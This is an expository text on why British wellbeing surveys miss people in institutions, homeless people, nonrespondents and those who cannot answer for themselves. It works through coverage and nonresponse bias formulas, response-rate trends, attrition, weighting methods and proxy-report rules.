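British household surveys leave out what ONS calls the "non-private household" population. This includes people living in care homes, long-stay hospitals, prisons, immigration removal centres, military accommodation, hostels and student halls, as well as Travellers on caravan sites, homeless people in bed and breakfasts, and people sleeping rough.

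Household surveys also miss sofa surfers, who stay with friends or relatives because they have no home of their own. They often sleep at addresses on the sampling frame, but the surveys collect no information about people who stay at an address without usually living there, as the housing researcher Glen Bramley explains in *Just Measuring the Missing Margins is not Rocket Science*.

The gaps are larger in poorer countries. *Missing Millions and Measuring Progress towards the Millennium Development Goals* (Carr-Hill, 2012) lists three groups that household surveys omit by design: homeless people, people in institutions (including refugee camps), and nomads. Another three tend to be missing in practice: people in unstable or overcrowded households, people in urban slums, and people in areas too dangerous for interviewers. Carr-Hill argues that these six groups are a good working definition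 of the "poorest of the poor".

### How address lists and old censuses miss people

Someone who moves between a refuge, a hostel and a relative's spare room may go years without an address of their own on Royal Mail's address file. Bowstead, in *Unsettled populations*, gives the example of women who leave home to escape a violent partner. The Crime Survey for England and Wales records whether people experienced domestic abuse in the past 12 months, but its sample comes from the same file, so it cannot reach many of the women who fled such abuse.

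Countries without a reliable address file usually start from the last census. In the large international survey programmes, statisticians pick census areas at random, giving populous areas a higher chance. Fieldworkers then list the households in each area, and interviewers return later to visit about 20 of them. Thomson, Bhattarai and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Unintentional Exclusion of Vulnerable and Mobile Households in Traditional Surveys*, describe three ways in which this procedure loses people:

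- The census is out of date. In one of the main programmes, the average frame since 2000 was seven years old and the oldest was 30, so settlements that had grown up in the meantime were missing or too small.
- Weeks or months pass between the listing and the interviews, and mobile people have moved on by then.
- Fieldworkers often assume that one household lives in each dwelling, so they overlook people who share.

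Thomson and colleagues tested an alternative in Kathmandu. Instead of the census, they used a computer model's population estimates for small grid squares, based on satellite images and other recent data. Fieldworkers followed the usual two steps in half of the sampled areas. In the other half, they listed and interviewed every household in a much smaller area on the same day. They found an average of 1.9 households per dwelling with the same-day method, compared with 1.0 with the usual method.

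The researchers also used a broader definition of a household than standard surveys do. Under a common standard definition, the same-day samples would have shrunk by 10% in Kathmandu, 17% in Dhaka and 11% in Hanoi, and would have lost almost half of their single adults. However, the usual method found more people living in tents and shacks than the new one did.

### How many people are missing

Two estimates of the number of people missing from survey frames worldwide are in use, both from Carr-Hill. The 2012 article put the number at 300 to 350 million. Carr-Hill (2013), in *Missing Millions and Measuring Development Progress*, put it at 250 million. Carr-Hill (2015), in *Non-Household Populations*, kept 250 million as a minimum and added an estimate of about half a million of the poorest people in the UK. Chávez Villegas and Samman (2015), in *Exclusion in household surveys*, give 300 to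 350 million and cite the 2013 article, although the figure in that article's abstract is 250 million.

To reach the higher figure, Carr-Hill added up estimates for each group. He counted everyone in prison (9.8 million) and in hospital (about 20 million beds), and two-thirds of military personnel. He doubled the official number of refugees to allow for unregistered ones. He also assumed, based partly on informal conversations with census officials, that surveys miss 10% to 20% of nomads and slum dwellers. The total came to between 171 and 322 million. He then raised it to 300 to 350 million to allow for groups he could not count, such as people in dangerous areas.

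The result is accurate to an order of magnitude at best. More than a billion people live in slums, so the 10% to 20% assumption alone adds 100 to 200 million. Some of the other inputs are probably too high. Most hospital patients go home within days and can answer a survey there, and the military figure includes reservists, many of whom live in ordinary homes.

Estimates of homelessness are even less certain, because countries define it differently. Chávez Villegas and Samman cite official figures of about 32,000 homeless people in Bangladesh in 1999 and 8.1 million in Egypt in 1996. Bangladesh counted people found in stations, markets and other public places on census night. Egypt included anyone living in unsuitable housing, such as a shack, a rooftop or a cemetery.

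European figures on people in institutions are much better. Schanze (2023) used the 2011 census in *Hard to Survey and Negligible* to show that 1.3% of Europeans, about 6.6 million people, lived in institutions. In England, the share was around 2%. Even a census has trouble counting this group, though. ONS had to use estimates to add over 200,000 residents of communal establishments to the 2021 count for England and Wales.

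Counts of homeless people in England depend heavily on what is counted and for how long:

- *Rough sleeping snapshot in England* (2026) estimates that 4,793 people slept rough on a single night in autumn 2025, the highest figure on record.
- *Rough sleeping data framework, April to June 2026* (2026) gives 8,748 people over the whole of June 2026.
- Homeless Link, which represents homelessness charities, counts 34,451 bedspaces in homelessness accommodation.
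- At the end of 2024, councils were housing 127,890 households in temporary accommodation, 16% more than a year earlier.

A zero in homelessness statistics does not always mean that nobody is homeless. In the 2021 census, 114 of the 331 local areas in England and Wales recorded no homeless people because, ONS explains, nobody there had filled in a form at a place identified as a homeless hostel or shelter. *Missing Women* (Wright, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) reports that a separate census of women sleeping rough, run by charities, found 162 women in six areas where the government's snapshot had recorded none. Some of that difference may come from how long each count lasted and whom it included.

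### The coverage bias formula

How much these gaps distort an average depends on two things, the share of people who are missing and how different they are. If a share *q* of the target population is outside the frame, and the mean score is *c* for people on it and *m* for people outside it, then the true mean is (1 − *q*)*c* + *qm*. Subtracting this from the mean for people on the frame gives the coverage bias:

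*c* − true mean = *q*(*c* − *m*)

Schanze applies this formula to people in institutions, but it works for any missing group. Suppose 2% of adults are missing and score 3 points lower on average than everyone else. The published mean is then too high by 0.02 × 3 = 0.06 points, which is small compared with the 0.2-point fall in the British mean since early 2019.

The same formula gives the share of people with low satisfaction. If that share is 5.0% among people on the frame and 40% among those outside it, the true share is 0.98 × 5.0% + 0.02 × 40% = 5.7%. One in seven people with low satisfaction would be missing from the figures. Someone who checked only the mean might reasonably conclude that the missing 2% did not matter, but a minister planning services for the least satisfied people would underestimate how many there are.

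Very small groups hardly affect either figure. About 8 people in 100,000 sleep rough in England on a given night. If they all scored 0, including them would lower a mean of 7.5 by 0.0006 points.

Household surveys miss a much larger share of some age groups than of the population as a whole. In many European regions, more than 15% of people aged 85 and over live in institutions. If these residents score one point lower than others of their age, a household survey overstates the mean for that age group by at least 0.15 points. With the same gap, leaving out the 1.3% of all Europeans who live in institutions would produce an error of only 0.013 points. Schanze therefore recommends that survey designers who want to reduce this bias consider including retirement and nursing homes.

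Coverage bias does less harm to trends if it stays constant, because the same error then appears in every year and cancels out. But a policy can change how well the missing people are doing. In the example town, the 40 people outside the frame gain a point under policy B and lose one under A and C. Even if weighting corrects perfectly for everyone who does not answer, the survey gives these results:

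| | Published mean | True mean | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 7.41 | 7.27 | 0.14 |
| Policy A | 7.53 | 7.35 | 0.18 |
| Policy B | 7.47 | 7.37 | 0.10 |
| Policy C | 7.47 | 7.29 | 0.18 |

Policy A's mean in the survey is 0.06 points higher than policy B's, although B has the higher true mean. B and C have the same survey mean because they differ only in what happens to the 40 people the survey leaves out.

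### What is known about their wellbeing

The most detailed scores for homeless people in England come from a study for Homes England, the government's housing agency. Roberts, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Wellbeing Impacts of Temporary Accommodation & Social Housing*, asked councils and housing associations to send residents an online survey with the four ONS questions. Among 1,994 people in temporary accommodation, mean life satisfaction was 4.31, compared with 7.45 for the UK as a whole. For those who had been there more than three years, it was 3.98.

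Scores also varied with the type of accommodation, averaging 4.63 among people in hostels and self-contained homes and 3.33 among those in bed and breakfasts, bedsits, refuges and similar places. The researchers grouped the accommodation types after seeing which had similar scores, so the grouping may somewhat exaggerate the difference.

These scores suggest that a gap of 3 points is realistic for homeless people, but they have two weaknesses. First, respondents chose whether to take part, with a prize draw as an incentive. Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that people in the worst circumstances may have been less able to answer, or keener to describe their situation. Second, 68% of respondents in temporary accommodation lived in a self-contained flat or house, which may well be on the address file. Those in bed and breakfasts and refuges probably better represent people outside the frame,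 and their scores were lower.

The study also shows how a survey can bring a group into government appraisals, by giving officials a figure for weighing up new housing schemes that they would not otherwise have had. People who had moved from temporary accommodation into social housing in the previous three years scored 6.16. After adjusting for differences in health, finances, loneliness and other characteristics, the researchers estimated the gain from moving at 0.86 points, worth £13,771 per adult per year in 2024 prices. They compared different people at one point in time, so the move may not have caused the whole gain.

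Most of the evidence on people sleeping rough is about mental health. For its *Rough Sleeping Questionnaire 2025* (2026), the housing ministry (MHCLG) interviewed 966 people who had slept rough in the previous year, and 83% reported a mental health need. Of those with a need, 71% reported depression, 65% reported anxiety, and only 44% had received treatment in the past year. Interviewers found participants at 77 hostels, day centres and other services, so people who avoid services are probably underrepresented.

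Prisons have a far larger source of data, a survey of prisoners that the prisons inspectorate for England and Wales has run for over 20 years. Researchers can now apply to use answers from more than 100,000 prisoners. Bowstead lists topics including safety, health, family visits and preparation for release. The answers show what prisoners think of prison conditions, but they cannot simply replace answers to the ONS question about life as a whole.

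The evidence on care home residents is more indirect. Schanze reports that people who are widowed, lack family support or are in poor health are more likely to move into a home. Among the older Americans in the previous section, bereavement and worsening health were each associated with a drop in satisfaction of about 0.2 points. These findings suggest that residents are less satisfied than other people their age, but they provide little evidence about the effect of the home itself, where some people may gain company and better care.

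Other missing groups may be no less satisfied than average. Student housing and homes for older people were the most common types of institution in England, and there is no obvious reason to expect students in halls to score 3 points below the national mean. If the missing 2% scored an average of only one point below the national mean, the bias would fall from 0.06 to 0.02 points.

### The ONS and Joseph Rowntree Foundation study

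ONS and the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, a charity that works on poverty, commissioned a study of how to include these people in official figures on living standards and wellbeing. Bramley, Sosenko and Wood (2018), in *Scoping project to investigate the alternatives for including non-household populations*, reviewed existing data on nine types of communal resident and proposed a way to survey each one. They wanted any new survey to use the four ONS wellbeing questions so that its results could be compared with the national figures.

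Their main recommendation was that ONS explore whether the proposed surveys were feasible. They also suggested a study of sofa surfers that would ask people in ordinary households whether they had ever sofa surfed, and collect details from temporary guests whom surveys normally ignore. For homeless people, they proposed testing two methods in the same towns, one that finds people through the services they use and one that finds them where they sleep.

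The project was supposed to have a second stage to test specific methods in detail, but ONS wrote in its summary that nobody had yet commissioned it. ONS has since done some smaller studies, including interviews with 40 women in temporary safe accommodation, but the main surveys have not changed. *Severe poverty and destitution in the UK* (Bramley, July 2026) still listed temporary residents and people outside private households among those whom mainstream surveys do not cover.

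The delay is partly financial. The study warned that the new surveys would need significant investment, and ONS was under pressure to replace interviews with administrative records. Bramley objected that nobody can measure wellbeing without asking people about it.

### Finding people through services

When researchers have no list of a population to sample from, they can sometimes survey its members at the services they use for help. For the Joseph Rowntree Foundation's studies of destitution, researchers choose a range of areas, identify food banks, day centres, advice agencies and similar services there, and survey the people who use them. Destitution means being unable to afford essentials such as food, heating and shelter. *Destitution 2018 Technical Report* (2018) describes the survey as a census of service users in each area. The latest round took six weeks in late 2025 and collected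 over 4,800 responses from users of 121 services in 18 local authorities, according to I-SPHERE (2025), the Heriot-Watt University group that led it.

This approach reaches many people whom household surveys miss. Bramley estimates that 25% to 40% of destitute households do not appear in the main household income survey or others like it.

A sample of a service's visitors contains too many regulars. Suppose 100 people visit a day centre every week and another 520 come once a year, spread evenly over the year. In a typical week, interviewers meet the 100 regulars and 10 of the others, so regulars make up 91% of the sample but only 16% of the year's visitors. Similarly, in the destitution data, people whom official surveys miss or rarely reach made up 37% of those using crisis services in a given week in 2025, but 25% of those using them over a year. Researchers can correct for the excess of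 regulars by asking people how often they come and giving frequent visitors less weight. They also need to ask about other services, because someone who uses both a food bank and a day centre could appear twice.

People who do not seek help remain missing. Even in Scotland, where councils have the widest duties to homeless people, about 30% of adults who reported having been homeless had not applied to a council for assistance.

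### Surveying institutions

Institutions are easier to find than homeless people, and staff usually know who lives there. The scoping study proposed online surveys for students in halls, extra questions in existing surveys of the armed forces, and questionnaires or interviews in other institutions. Schanze mentions a list of more than 150 survey programmes worldwide that cover residents of institutions, nearly half of them focusing on nursing and retirement homes.

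However, managers can refuse access, and some residents are too ill to answer for themselves. Carr-Hill adds that such surveys tend to be expensive and their results are hard to combine with those of the main household survey.

A cheaper option is to keep following people who enter an institution after joining a survey at home. ESRC (2022), Britain's main funder of social research, reports that the panel study Understanding Society includes people who have been in prison, in residential homes or homeless. The number of panel members entering these groups each year was generally lower than administrative records suggest, so the panel loses some of these people or never recruits them.

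### Linking records

Administrative records can show who has been in prison, in care or in temporary accommodation, and what they earned before. Linking these records to surveys reduces the number of interviews needed, but the records only include people the authorities have dealt with. Until 2018, for example, English homelessness records mostly covered families with children and others whom councils had a duty to house, and left out the much larger number of single homeless people.

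Records can also disappear. From 2003 to 2011, England collected consistent data on everyone who received housing-related support. The data included over 180,000 service contacts due to domestic abuse. The common system ended when the government handed the funding to councils. Bowstead found that providers now keep records in different formats, often lose them when they change computer systems, and hesitate to share them with competitors for the same contracts.

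Bowstead's own use of the older records shows how easily service data can mislead. In those records, 69% of the women who sought support because of domestic violence had moved away. Bowstead assumed that the same proportion of all victims had moved and were therefore missing from the Crime Survey. That assumption raises the estimated share of women who experienced domestic abuse in the past year from 7.3% to 23.0%.

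But women who ask for housing support are much more likely to move than other victims. The records show about 18,000 moves into temporary accommodation a year. Adding these to the Crime Survey's 7.3%, or about 1.6 million women, would raise that number by only about 1%. Many women move without contacting these services, but there would have to be nearly 200 times as many to justify the higher estimate. Bowstead is still right that the survey misses people because of the abuse it measures, and that ONS has little evidence for its view that the effect is small.

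### Putting the sources together

Each of these methods gives a figure for part of the population, and combining the figures can count people twice. Carr-Hill (2018), in *Finding and Counting Difficult to Reach Population Groups in the UK*, warns that a census can count someone both in an institution and with the household they have temporarily left. Similarly, an analyst who treated everyone in temporary accommodation as missing from the household survey would double-count those whose flats are on the address file.

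Bramley describes two ways to include missing groups in estimates of destitution. One pools the household survey and the service survey in a single statistical model. The other estimates the number of people in each missing group separately and uses the service survey to work out how many of them are destitute. The second could also work for low life satisfaction if someone asked people in these groups about it and had a reasonable estimate of each group's size.

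That estimate can matter as much as the scores. Suppose the council in the example town surveys people at a day centre and learns exactly how those outside the frame would score: 3.0 under policy A and 5.0 under policy B. If it knows that they make up 4% of the town, it calculates the true means and correctly prefers B, by 7.37 to 7.35. But the ranking reverses if it estimates their share at less than about 3%. At an estimate of 2%, it calculates 7.44 for A and 7.42 for B, and chooses the policy that leaves people outside the frame worse off.

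## People who do not answer or drop out

Most households that ONS selects never answer, and some people take part once and then drop out. How much their absence distorts the wellbeing figures depends on how satisfied they are, which the survey cannot measure without their answers.

### The nonresponse bias formula

Suppose each person has a score *y* and a probability *ρ* of answering if the survey selects them. In a large sample, the average among people who answer differs from the true average by approximately

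nonresponse bias = Cov(*ρ*, *y*) / *ρ̄*

where *ρ̄* is the average response rate. The covariance, Cov(*ρ*, *y*), is the population average of (*ρ* − *ρ̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*), and *ȳ* is the true mean score. It is positive if satisfied people are more likely to answer and zero if willingness to answer has no linear relationship with satisfaction.

The formula also works for a headcount if *y* is 1 for people with low satisfaction and 0 for everyone else. Suppose 10% of people have low satisfaction and respond at a rate of 30%, while the rest respond at 50%. Out of 1,000 people, 30 with low satisfaction and 450 others answer, so 30/480 = 6.25% of respondents have low satisfaction. In the formula, the average response rate is 0.48 and the covariance is 0.1 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 0.48 = −0.018. Dividing the covariance by the average response rate gives a bias of −0.0375, so the survey estimate is 3.75 percentage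 points too low.

The mean is less sensitive to missing respondents. If people with low satisfaction score 3 on average and everyone else scores 8, the true mean is 7.5 and the survey mean is 7.69.

A low response rate does not cause bias on its own. If both rates halve, to 15% for dissatisfied people and 25% for everyone else, the survey still shows 6.25% dissatisfied, because the covariance halves too. But if both rates fall by 20 percentage points, to 10% and 30%, it shows only 3.6%. The bias depends on how likely dissatisfied people are to answer relative to everyone else. A larger sample does not help, since twice as many invitations at the original rates would produce 60 dissatisfied people among 960 respondents, again 6.25%.

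Nonresponse can also create a false trend. If the response rate among dissatisfied people falls from 30% to 20% and everyone else's stays the same, the published share of people with low satisfaction drops from 6.25% to 4.3%. A minister could then announce that low satisfaction had fallen by about a third, even though nobody's life had improved.

A survey with a low response rate can rule out very little without some assumption about the people who do not answer. If a quarter of people answer and 5% of those respondents have low satisfaction, the true share could be anywhere from 1.25%, if no non-respondents have low satisfaction, to 76.25%, if all of them do.

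### Response rates today

Thomas (2026) reports in *The UK's flagship labour force survey may be getting more reliable* that the response rate of the LFS, which supplies most of the British wellbeing data, fell from 47.6% in the summer of 2013 to as low as 14.6% a decade later. By early 2026 it had risen to 25.5%, still little more than half the 2013 level.

The number of responses has recovered much further. ONS counted 77,927 in the last quarter of 2025, including some that it imputed. That is 33,689 more than at the low point in 2023 and about 7% fewer than in the same quarter of 2019.

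Response rates also depend on how many interviewers the survey office assigns. UKPOL's *ONS Admits Error Affecting Labour Market Data* reports that ONS recently assigned too few interviewers to the LFS between 3 May and 10 June, which lowered the response rate.

Response rates in the United States started much higher. The Current Population Survey, which is used to calculate the American unemployment rate, saw its response rate fall from 90% in 2013 to 82% in February 2020 and below 70% by 2024, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *After the Survey* (2026).

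### People who are hard to reach

Researchers cannot interview people who never answer, but they can compare people who answer the first call with people who answer only after many calls. Someone who picks up on the tenth call would have been a nonrespondent if the survey had stopped after nine.

Heffetz and Rabin (2013), in *Conclusions regarding cross-group differences in happiness depend on difficulty of reaching respondents*, compared the happiness of men and women in the University of Michigan's Surveys of Consumers, an American telephone survey. Women were happier than men among respondents who were easy to reach, but men were happier among those who were hard to reach.

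This could reverse a survey's conclusion. Suppose half of each sex is easy to reach. Easy-to-reach women score 7.6 and hard-to-reach women 7.0, while all men score 7.4. A survey of only the easy-to-reach people would put women 0.2 points ahead of men, whereas a survey of everyone would put them 0.1 behind. Weighting by sex would not correct the first result, because the women it reached, though the right share of the sample, score higher than those it missed.

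Respondents in the Michigan survey rated how happy they had been the day before, so the timing of the interview might explain part of the result. Busy people may answer only late in the day or at weekends, when their mood is different. In *Difficulty to Reach Respondents and Nonresponse Bias*, Heffetz and Reeves (2016) repeated the comparison with a question about life satisfaction in a large American health survey and found the same pattern, but with smaller differences.

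Their main analysis looked at facts that do not change with someone's mood, using three official American surveys. They grouped respondents by the number of calls or visits it took to interview them, then adjusted for differences in age, sex, education and other characteristics:

| Survey and response rate | Outcome | Easiest to reach | Hardest to reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current Population Survey, 90% | In work or looking for it | 64.1% | 69.0% |
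| Current Population Survey, 90% | Unemployment rate | 8.0% | 6.5% |
| Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System, 45% | Obesity | 29.7% | 26.6% |
| Consumer Expenditure Survey, about 70% | Household spending per quarter | $9,120 | $9,585 |

Ordinary weighting did not remove these differences. The health survey's official weights take account of age, sex, ethnicity, education, marital status, home ownership and other factors. With those weights, obesity was still more common among the people who were easiest to reach (29.4%) than among those who were hardest to reach (26.1%).

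The differences were also larger among people who answered for themselves. In the Current Population Survey, the share of these people who were in work or looking for it was 7.5 percentage points higher in the hardest group to reach than in the easiest. Among people whose relatives answered for them, the gap was 2.3 points. Heffetz and Reeves are cautious about this result because the two sets of people differ in age and education. But it is worrying for wellbeing statistics, which use only people's answers about themselves.

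When the American unemployment survey had a 90% response rate, Heffetz and Reeves considered its official estimates fairly accurate and their own findings about it mostly of academic interest. Their judgment is much less reassuring now that the rate is below 70%.

The direction of the bias is less obvious than the worked example suggests. In all three surveys, hard-to-reach people were younger, better educated, richer, more likely to have a job and less likely to be obese. If interviewers stop trying to reach people early, the survey may therefore include too many people who are at home because they are ill or out of work, which would make the population look less satisfied than it is. Refusals could have the opposite effect if people who are struggling are less willing to talk to an interviewer.

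### Do late respondents resemble people who never answer?

The comparison is most useful if people who never answer resemble those who answer late. Heffetz and Reeves review two studies that could check this because they had official records on both respondents and nonrespondents. Kreuter, Müller and Trappmann studied recipients of unemployment benefit in Germany. Adding hard-to-reach people made the sample more like the full population, but those people gave less accurate answers. On balance, the extra interviews improved the estimates of employment, age and citizenship but worsened the estimate of benefit receipt. Lin and Schaeffer studied child support and found that hard-to-reach respondents were mostly no more like nonrespondents than other respondents were.

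Experimental evidence also suggests that response rates can matter less than feared. Keeter and colleagues ran one telephone survey over five days, with a response rate of 36%, and another over eight weeks, with a rate of 61%. The results were mostly similar, except for respondents' demographic characteristics. However, the experiment cannot show how the remaining 39% would have answered, and the four outcomes in the American surveys show that the similarity does not hold for every question.

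### Unhappy, busy or unwilling

Late respondents who report lower satisfaction may not lead less satisfying lives. Chadi (2014), in *Dissatisfied with Life or with Being Interviewed?*, found a strong link between reported happiness and motivation to take part in a long-running German panel survey. The measures of motivation included how often interviewers had to contact someone and whether that person later stopped responding. The link might exist because unhappy people avoid surveys, or because reluctant respondents give more negative answers.

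When a survey office makes extra calls to reach reluctant people, the average satisfaction it records may fall for two reasons. Unhappy people may be more likely to avoid surveys, in which case the extra calls bring the average closer to the truth. Or people may understate their satisfaction because they were reluctant to take part, in which case the calls add answers that are too low. The office cannot tell from the fall alone whether the extra calls have improved the figure.

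Evidence from interviewers leaving the German panel favours the second explanation. It suggests that low motivation lowers reported satisfaction, particularly among younger people, married couples and parents, who may well be busy rather than unhappy. The first explanation may still hold for other people, such as someone too depressed to open the door.

### The move to telephone interviews in 2020

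The pandemic created a natural experiment in who answers a survey. Before March 2020, LFS interviewers normally visited households for the first interview and telephoned for later ones. On 17 March, ONS suspended the visits. It matched addresses to telephone numbers where it could and asked other households to get in touch. ONS compared the people who answered the APS before and after the change:

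| Share of respondents | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Renting their home | 27.2% | 20.6% |
| Owning their home outright | 44.0% | 49.6% |
| Aged 16 to 39 | 22.1% | 16.9% |
| Aged 60 to 79 | 38.3% | 42.4% |
| Single and never married | 24.0% | 20.5% |

The population can hardly have changed this much in three months. ONS explains that younger people are less likely to have a landline and more likely to rent. The number of people who gave valid answers to the wellbeing questions also fell, from 34,300 to 28,200.

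Losing renters matters because they report lower life satisfaction than homeowners. At the time, the weights adjusted for age, sex and local area but not for housing tenure, so ONS added tenure and applied the new weights from the second quarter of 2020. Each renter would have to count for about a third more to restore renters to their earlier share of the sample.

The new weights correct for the number of renters in the sample, but the renters who remained may differ from those who were missed. Those who remained either had a telephone number that ONS could find or had contacted the interviewers themselves. If tenants without a listed number were lonelier or poorer, the new weights gave more influence to renters who did not represent them. The experiment cannot show whether this happened, because the pandemic was changing people's satisfaction at the same time.

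ONS is confident that the reweighted figures are comparable with earlier ones, except that they may slightly exaggerate anxiety. Its best evidence is a calculation that adjusted the results for the first quarter of 2020 as though everyone had answered by telephone. Mean life satisfaction did not change significantly, while mean anxiety rose slightly.

### Why two ONS surveys disagree

ONS publishes two very different figures for low life satisfaction. In the APS, the share was 4.9% for October to December 2025 and 5.0% for the following quarter. In the Opinions and Lifestyle Survey, it was 11% for February (ONS, 2026). Both surveys use the same question and count scores from 0 to 4 as low. The second survey excludes Northern Ireland, whose population is far too small to explain the difference.

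APS respondents talk to an interviewer, while most people in the Opinions and Lifestyle Survey fill in a form online. The two surveys also recruit people differently. For the February 2026 Opinions and Lifestyle Survey, ONS drew 7,943 households from people who had already completed one of its surveys, and 3,236 people responded, a rate of 41%. That rate leaves out everyone who had refused the earlier survey. If half of the people invited to the earlier survey had refused, the response rate across both stages would be about 20%.

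In an article from the pandemic, to which it still directs readers, ONS attributes the difference in results more to the mode of interview than to the mix of respondents. It argues that weighting should remove most of the differences between the two samples, which leaves the mode as the most likely cause. It also cites earlier research which found that people describe their lives more favourably to an interviewer than on an online form, probably because they want to make a good impression (social desirability bias).

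The explanation is plausible, but ONS's own data support it only weakly. If people want to impress an interviewer, they should give their highest scores face to face. In the 2019 APS, however, mean life satisfaction was slightly lower face to face (7.67) than by telephone (7.71). This difference may partly reflect who had dropped out, because interviewers mostly visited people for the first interview and telephoned those who were still taking part a year later.

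ONS also found no significant difference between telephone and online answers in the spring 2020 Opinions and Lifestyle Survey. But few people answered by telephone, and some did so because they could not use the online form.

The bias formula gives a sense of how much nonresponse would have to explain. If the APS shows a low share of 5%, the true share depends on how likely people with low satisfaction are to respond compared with everyone else, after weighting:

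| Likelihood of responding, relative to everyone else | True low share |
|---|---|
| Equally likely | 5.0% |
| 80% as likely | 6.2% |
| 60% as likely | 8.1% |
| 43% as likely | 10.9% |

Nonresponse could account for the whole difference only if dissatisfied people were less than half as likely to answer the APS as other people of the same age, sex, area and tenure, but just as likely as everyone else to answer the Opinions and Lifestyle Survey, which requires them to agree twice. This seems unlikely, so ONS is probably right that mode matters more. But nonresponse could account for a few percentage points, which would be a large error in a published figure of 5%.

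The proportion of British adults counted as having low life satisfaction is roughly twice as high in one government survey as in the other. An experiment that randomly assigned similar people to a telephone interview or an online form would show how much the survey method affects answers, as long as the two groups had similar response rates. It would not show which answers were more honest.

### People who leave a panel

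Attrition is easier to study than refusal at the first interview, because researchers know what people said before they left. Among older Americans, for example, people who died or dropped out had been less satisfied than those who stayed.

Herrera, Devilat and colleagues (2020), in *Does the selective attrition of a panel survey of older people affect…*, found a similar pattern in a Chilean panel that lost 38.8% of its members in two years, or 32.9% without counting deaths. People who dropped out had been less satisfied than those who stayed, but had not reported more symptoms of depression. People without a partner and people with less confidence in their ability to cope were more likely to leave.

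But attrition hardly affected the study's regressions, which estimate how satisfaction varies with characteristics such as having a partner. Herrera and colleagues fitted the same models to people who later left and people who stayed, and found similar relationships. Weighting the data to correct for attrition made no substantial difference either.

Attrition can badly distort an average without distorting a regression. Suppose people with a partner have a mean score of 7.5, people without one have a mean of 6.5, and the groups are the same size. A fifth of each group then drops out, and those people score 2 points below their group's mean. The remaining members average 8.0 and 7.0. The difference between the groups is still one point, but the overall mean has risen from 7.0 to 7.5. The Chilean result is therefore reassuring for researchers who study what correlates with satisfaction, but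 not for officials who need to know how satisfied people are.

In *Attrition in the Swiss Household Panel*, Voorpostel and Lipps studied a Swiss survey that interviewed the same households every year from 1999 to 2009. Of the 9,712 people in their analysis of individual cooperation, 77% took part whenever interviewers reached their household, 15% missed some interviews and came back, and 8% left for good.

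The Swiss study measured satisfaction with particular parts of life rather than overall life satisfaction. Each extra point of satisfaction with finances, on a scale from 0 to 10, went with about 6% lower odds of dropping out for good and 7% lower odds of missing some interviews, other things being equal. Satisfaction with living arrangements made no clear difference.

The odds of leaving the panel for good were also about twice as high for people who had gained or lost a partner, and about 75% higher for those who had started or stopped working. A panel that loses these people understates how often people's lives change.

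People whose satisfaction with their finances had risen were also more likely to leave, while a fall had no significant effect. Voorpostel and Lipps suggest that people who take on more commitments may no longer have time for the survey, though they describe the effects of change on dropout as generally weak. As with the hard-to-reach Americans, some of the missing people may be busy and doing well.

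Reaching a household and persuading its members to take part are also different problems. Swiss homeowners were easier to contact than tenants, but once interviewers had reached the household, homeowners were more likely to miss some interviews. More calls might therefore bring in more tenants but do little to reduce the interviews homeowners miss.

### Inverse-probability weighting

The standard correction for nonresponse, inverse-probability weighting, weights each respondent by 1/*ρ*, where *ρ* is their probability of responding. This is why each minority respondent in the example town could count as four people. In the first example of this section, each of the 30 dissatisfied respondents would count as 1/0.3 people and each of the 450 others as 1/0.5. The weighted totals would be 100 and 900, which gives the true share of dissatisfied people, 10%.

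To correct for nonresponse among dissatisfied people, an analyst would need to know their response rate, and therefore how satisfied the nonrespondents were. In practice, statisticians have to rely on characteristics such as age and tenure.

Suppose the 1,000 people in the example consist of 400 renters, of whom 70 have low satisfaction, and 600 homeowners, of whom 30 do. The analyst knows who rents and weights by tenure:

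| What response depends on | Low share before weighting | Low share after weighting | True low share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenure: renters 30%, homeowners 50% | 8.6% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Satisfaction: low 30%, others 50% | 6.25% | 6.35% | 10.0% |

When response depends only on housing tenure, the renters who answer are typical of renters, and weighting by tenure removes the whole error. Statisticians call this missing at random, although response is random only within each group.

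Weighting by housing tenure barely helps when satisfaction itself affects whether people respond. Renters respond at 46.5% and homeowners at 49%, so their weights are almost the same. Within each group, the people who answer are still more satisfied on average than the group as a whole. Statisticians call this missing not at random, and they cannot tell how large the error is from the respondents' answers alone.

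Panel surveys offer better information because analysts can include people's earlier satisfaction scores in the weights. But those scores don't reflect anything that happened after the last interview. If someone who scored 8 last year loses their job, falls to 3 and stops answering, analysts give slightly more weight to the remaining participants who scored 8 last year, most of whom have probably not just lost their job.

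Heffetz and Rabin suggest giving more weight to people who were hard to reach, or extending the trend from easy-to-reach to hard-to-reach respondents to include people who never answered. Heffetz and Reeves apply the second method to obesity. They treat their four groups of respondents as roughly the easier-to-reach half of the population, continue the downward trend in obesity through four more groups, and conclude that the survey may overstate obesity by about two percentage points. They present this only as an illustration, since the trend may not continue.

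Suppose again that half of the majority and a quarter of the minority in the example town answer, and that the answers cannot be weighted by group. The survey then gives a mean of 7.61 under policy A and 7.48 under policy B, although B is better on a full count. If the minority also become less willing to answer as their lives get worse, so that their response rate under policy A falls from 25% to 10%, the survey mean under A rises to 7.66.

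## People who cannot report their own wellbeing

Some people have no life satisfaction score even though their household takes part in the survey. Advanced dementia, severe intellectual disability or acute illness can stop someone from understanding or answering a question about their life as a whole, and young children struggle to make such an abstract judgement. Some of these adults live in care homes, which most household surveys leave out. Many others live with relatives who could describe them to an interviewer.

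### The rule against proxy reports

British interviewers will let a relative answer questions about someone's job but not about that person's life satisfaction. The Government Statistical Service's *Personal Well-being* (2019), which sets standard wording for government surveys, tells interviewers to ask the wellbeing questions only of people who are at least 16 and answering for themselves. ONS applies the rule to all its surveys because it wants people to assess their own wellbeing. ONS's *Personal well-being user guide* adds that statisticians used to make assumptions about how health or income affected people's wellbeing, whereas these questions let people decide what matters.

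The OECD guidelines also call proxy reports inappropriate, and the European Commission (2012) banned them by law from a set of wellbeing questions that EU countries asked in 2013. But the OECD also wants surveys to represent the whole adult population, and no survey can fully meet both standards if some adults cannot answer.

Most people whose relatives answer for them could have answered themselves. Martin and Geiger (2025), in *Is the rise in sickness on the UK Labour Force Survey*, combined LFS data from 2002 to 2024:

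| Group | Share of responses given by a proxy |
|---|---|
| Students not in the labour force | 71% |
| People whose main health condition is cognitive | 55% |
| People with no health condition | 38% |
| Full-time workers | 37% |
| People out of the labour force because of long-term sickness | 28% |
| People whose main health condition is mental | 26% |

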